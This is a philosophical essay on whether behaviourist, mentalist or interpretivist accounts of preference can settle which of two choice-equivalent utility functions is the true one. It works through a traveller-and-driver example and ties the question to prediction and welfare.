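Predictive success can support one utility function over another only if the two predict different choices, and some pairs never do. A man who likes tea best but always takes the drink he enjoys least chooses exactly like a man who likes water best and takes the drink he enjoys most. Similarly, a traveller could have a terminal desire to reward accurate predictors that is just strong enough to make him pay each driver exactly what a self-interested traveller would. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether there is a fact in such cases about which utility function is the true one.

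### Utility as a summary of choices

Behaviourists about preferences hold that a utility function is only a compact description of what an agent chooses. On this view, the traveller prefers paying to keeping the cent if he pays, or would pay, when he could keep it. Two functions that imply the same choices are then like the same length given in metres and in centimetres, and it makes no sense to ask which is true.

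The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, published in 2008. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it:

- Economists should test their theories only against evidence about choices.
- The content of a theory is what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory.
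- A theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something.

Gul and Pesendorfer accept that economists get ideas from psychology, and they call this common practice in a passage quoted by the blog Noahpinion (2015). They object when someone uses facts about the brain to reject a model that isn't about brains. Pesendorfer's slides *The Idea of Neuroeconomics* give the example of risk aversion, which some researchers trace to fear and to a part of the brain called the amygdala. Economists call a woman risk averse if, for example, she would rather have 50 coins for certain than an even chance of 0 or 100. This describes which lotteries she takes, so a brain scan can't refute it.

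The slides treat in the same way a theory by Kőszegi and Rabin, in which people judge each option partly by comparing it with a reference point, the option they end up choosing. The slides state that the choices this theory allows are exactly those of someone who can compare any two options but whose preferences need not be transitive. She might be indifferent between a mug and a pen, and between the pen and a notebook, yet prefer the mug to the notebook. For a behaviourist, the theory has no further content. The slides acknowledge that Kőszegi and Rabin would call this beside the point. They think that the feeling of loss when someone gives up a mug is real, and that people give it too much weight because they forget how quickly it passes.

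### What preferences are and what counts as evidence

One can agree with Gul and Pesendorfer about evidence but disagree with them about what preferences are. Dietrich and List point out that archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist who looks only at receipts can treat them as evidence of something in the shopper's mind, as the term "revealed preference" suggests. Conversely, someone who thinks preferences are just patterns in choices could still ask the shopper questions, because her answers may help forecast what she will buy.

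Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behaviourist account of preferences because it makes decision theory widely applicable, not because she doubts that people have minds. People choose out of habit, impulse or duty, or after long deliberation, and researchers have also applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If a preference is only a pattern in choices, one theory can cover all these agents, and nobody has to establish how each of them decides.

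Thoma's main example is her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, when she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To be consistent, a ranking of her options has to compare outcomes more detailed than coffee and tea, such as coffee on a day with no meeting, when she isn't running late and there is enough left for her flatmate, and tea on the same sort of day. Thoma doubts that a sleepy person making coffee has any attitude to an outcome described in such detail, because all that crosses her mind is that she likes the taste of coffee.

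According to Thoma, broad desires of this kind explain what people do, and an observer can infer them from a detailed pattern of choices. If a child swaps one trading card for another and says she preferred the new one, we have learned almost nothing, because we wanted to know whether it was prettier or completed a set.

This makes Thoma's position milder than it first appears. She could say that the traveller's preference for paying is just his tendency to pay and still think there is a fact about whether he is fond of the driver.

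One objection to behaviourism is that a preference can't explain a choice if the preference is the choice. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that explanations can work by unifying many cases instead of naming a cause. For example, we understand one payment better when we see that it belongs to a pattern.

Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, rejects these defences but thinks the methods economists use to infer utility functions from choices remain useful. One of his objections concerns beliefs. Sam mistakes wasabi for avocado and eats a spoonful. If we conclude that Sam prefers wasabi, we will predict Sam's next meal badly.

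Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) had already accepted that economists need to consider the agent's beliefs when they describe the options. She thought they could still treat the preference itself as a pattern in choices. Under her rule, the description includes any feature that would change the agent's choice if the agent believed it was present or absent. Beck objects that these are the features the agent cares about, so the rule still depends on the agent's motives.

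Schwarz doubts that Thoma's requirement is enough. Suppose you know that one cup contains water and the other petrol, but you are wrong about which is which, and you pick up the petrol. Describing your options as "taking water" and "taking petrol" seems consistent with your beliefs, yet you don't prefer petrol.

### Preferences as causes of choices

Mentalists hold that preferences are states of mind that, together with beliefs, cause choices. In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation. Someone prefers A to B if she judges A better after considering everything she finds relevant. Dietrich and List require only a state that plays the role of a preference, which is to motivate the agent's actions, whether or not she is aware of it.

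Their main argument is about how scientists treat things they can't observe directly:

1. The best theories of economic decisions contain something that plays the role of preferences and something that plays the role of beliefs.
2. In any normal science, we provisionally accept that whatever our best theories have to contain is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

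So we should accept that preferences and beliefs are real, just as we accept electrons.

A behaviourist can reply that useful descriptions often contain things we don't take literally. Samuelson's ball rolls down a slope as if it were minimising an integral, but physicists don't look for a part of the ball that does the minimising. Dietrich and List think scientists shouldn't pick and choose which things in their best theories to take literally. Thoma uses her breakfast choices to raise a different difficulty, which is that the detailed preferences in an economist's model don't seem to do what desires do. Beck answers that economics can define the role of preferences for itself. On this view, whatever mechanism leads Thoma to choose coffee on quiet days and tea before meetings is her preference, even if she is aware of only part of it.

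I find this answer persuasive, but it leaves our question open. The argument from scientific practice gives us reason to think that the man who drinks water has preferences of some kind. It doesn't show whether he likes water or likes tea and chooses badly, because both explanations contain something that plays the role of a preference. Dietrich and List accept that some differences between utility functions are empty, such as the choice of zero and unit. For other differences, they recommend looking for more evidence.

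### Evidence other than choices

The evidence Dietrich and List have in mind includes what people say, how their bodies react and what happens in their brains. The dinner guest who leaves the last apple may have complicated preferences about apples and the company she eats them in, or she may be following a rule of politeness. Even if both explanations imply the same choices, her honest explanation of her choice would be different in each case. Schipper (2009), in *How mindless is standard economics really?*, argues that standard economics already relies on such evidence, because no general procedure for observing choices can reveal all of its content.

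Such evidence has limits too. We could ask the traveller why he paid. If he says he can't stand the driver and paid only because refusers never leave the desert, we learn a lot. If he says he felt warmly towards the driver, we learn less, because on Drescher's account he might feel that way even if he cares only about himself.

Reaction times mostly show how close a decision was, since people tend to take longer over options they value almost equally. Someone who always picks the drink he enjoys least should therefore hesitate over the same pairs as someone with the same tastes who always picks the one he enjoys most. Timing his choices could show that he likes coffee and tea almost equally, but not which one he likes more.

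The value of brain measurements depends on how researchers learn to interpret them. Suppose they look for activity that increases when a person gets something he likes. If they identify it from this man's own choices, they will label his response to water as liking. If they identify it in other people and then find that his is strongest when he gets tea, they have learned something they couldn't have learned from his choices. This still assumes that his brain resembles other people's in this respect, but that is easier to check than the assumption that he chooses what he likes.

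### The best overall interpretation

The philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis held a view between behaviourism and mentalism, often called interpretivism. Lewis described decision theory as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". Davidson, in a 1974 passage quoted in the lecture slides *what are preferences*, called subjective values and probabilities "interrelated constructs of decision theory". On this view, we assign someone beliefs and desires together, to make sense of everything they say and do. The traveller's desires are the ones included in the best overall interpretation of him.

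Interpreters follow what Davidson called the principle of charity, preferring readings on which a person is mostly reasonable. They would sooner say that Ann carries Ben's shopping because she likes him than that she dislikes him and always acts against her own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann also needed assumptions about how rational people are, but they treated these as assumptions about a planner, which an observer might get wrong. For an interpretivist, charity is part of what it means to want something, so if an interpretation fits everything about Ann better than any rival, no further fact could make it false.

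Two interpretations may fit equally well. Davidson accepted this and compared it to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. That comparison works for a change of zero and unit, but it is harder to accept when the traveller likes the driver on one interpretation and dislikes him on the other. Lewis was more reluctant, and said that if anyone proved that two really different interpretations could both meet every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that we hadn't yet found all the constraints.

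Charity can also mislead us about people who really do choose badly. If we see only which drinks the man picks, the charitable reading is that he likes water. An interpretivist would consider much more, including what he says about tea and how he looks when he drinks it. If his words and expressions all pointed to water, an interpretivist would count him as a man who likes water.

### Predicting the next payment

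Whether this matters depends on what we want a utility function for. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) contrasts the mentalistic and behaviouristic readings. Dietrich and List report that he prefers the mentalistic reading when we use the theory to explain choices and the behaviouristic one when we use it to advise people how to choose.

Suppose ten perfect predictors have each rescued the traveller, and he has paid each of them a cent. If an eleventh rescues him, we will predict that he pays again, whether we think he likes drivers or think he cares only about himself and compares policies. We can therefore use whichever utility function is more convenient. A mentalist will add that one of the two functions describes him wrongly, and an interpretivist will add that perhaps neither is the better interpretation yet, but both can make the same prediction as the behaviourist.

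Suppose the next driver rescues everyone. A traveller who likes drivers will pay, and a self-interested one won't. A behaviourist can agree that the two utility functions differ here, because she counts the choices a traveller would make as well as those he has made. But we have to forecast this choice before we see it, and his ten payments fit both functions.

Which function we use therefore matters a great deal in a new setting, and evidence other than choices is most useful there. Beck discusses an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which neither Tony nor Vince contributes to the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will contribute, and regrets that the fair won't take place. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Their choices so far are the same, but Tony's regret suggests he would contribute if he expected his neighbours to, while Vince still wouldn't.

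Beck argues that behaviourists can't easily explain why Tony's regret is relevant, since they don't treat it as evidence of what lies behind his choice. They could answer that people who express regret have often changed their behaviour, so regret is a statistical sign like any other. That seems reasonable, but only a behaviourist who lets economists look at something besides choices can say it. An economist who ignored Tony's regret on principle would make worse forecasts, whatever preferences turn out to be. Similarly, if we want to know what the traveller will do when a driver rescues everyone, we should ask him why he paid the others.

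In *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2010) regard useful predictions and ways of understanding the world as related but different goals of economic theory. In familiar settings, a model can predict well without helping us understand the world. But in new settings, a model that matches how the traveller actually decides is more likely to be right about drivers nobody has thought of yet.

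### Judging what is good for the traveller

Two utility functions can imply the same choices in every possible situation and still differ on what would benefit the agent. Suppose the traveller pays his cent, but the bank loses the transfer and returns the money to his account. If he cares only about himself, the error leaves him a cent better off, but if he has a terminal desire to reward accurate predictors, it leaves him worse off, because he valued rewarding the predictor more than the cent.

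The hitchhiker's choices can't show which utility function is his true one. Under either function, he wouldn't press a button that cancels the payment. If he were someone who would press it, the driver would have predicted that and left him in the desert.

In their abstract, Gul and Pesendorfer distinguish the "choice utility" that governs what people do from the "true utility" that makes them happy, and their critics want to judge welfare by the second. Pesendorfer answers in his slides that the economists' notion of welfare is a definition rather than a theory, so evidence can't disprove it, and critics can only offer another definition. If we define the traveller's welfare by his choices, we might say that the refund makes him worse off, because he would never have asked for it. That would be strange, since he cares only about his own money. Alternatively, we could treat an accidental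 refund as a different outcome from one he requests, but then he has never chosen between having it and not having it, so we can't use the definition to say whether it makes him better off.

A mentalist will say the answer depends on what led him to pay, even if we never find out. An interpretivist will look at the rest of his life, such as whether he is pleased when accurate predictors prosper and what he says about the bank's mistake. If a friend notices the mistake and wonders whether to send the driver the cent on his behalf, both would advise the friend to find out more first. They would disagree only if the friend learned everything about him and the two explanations still fitted equally well. The mentalist could then say that the friend might be making a mistake, while the interpretivist would say there was nothing left to be mistaken about.
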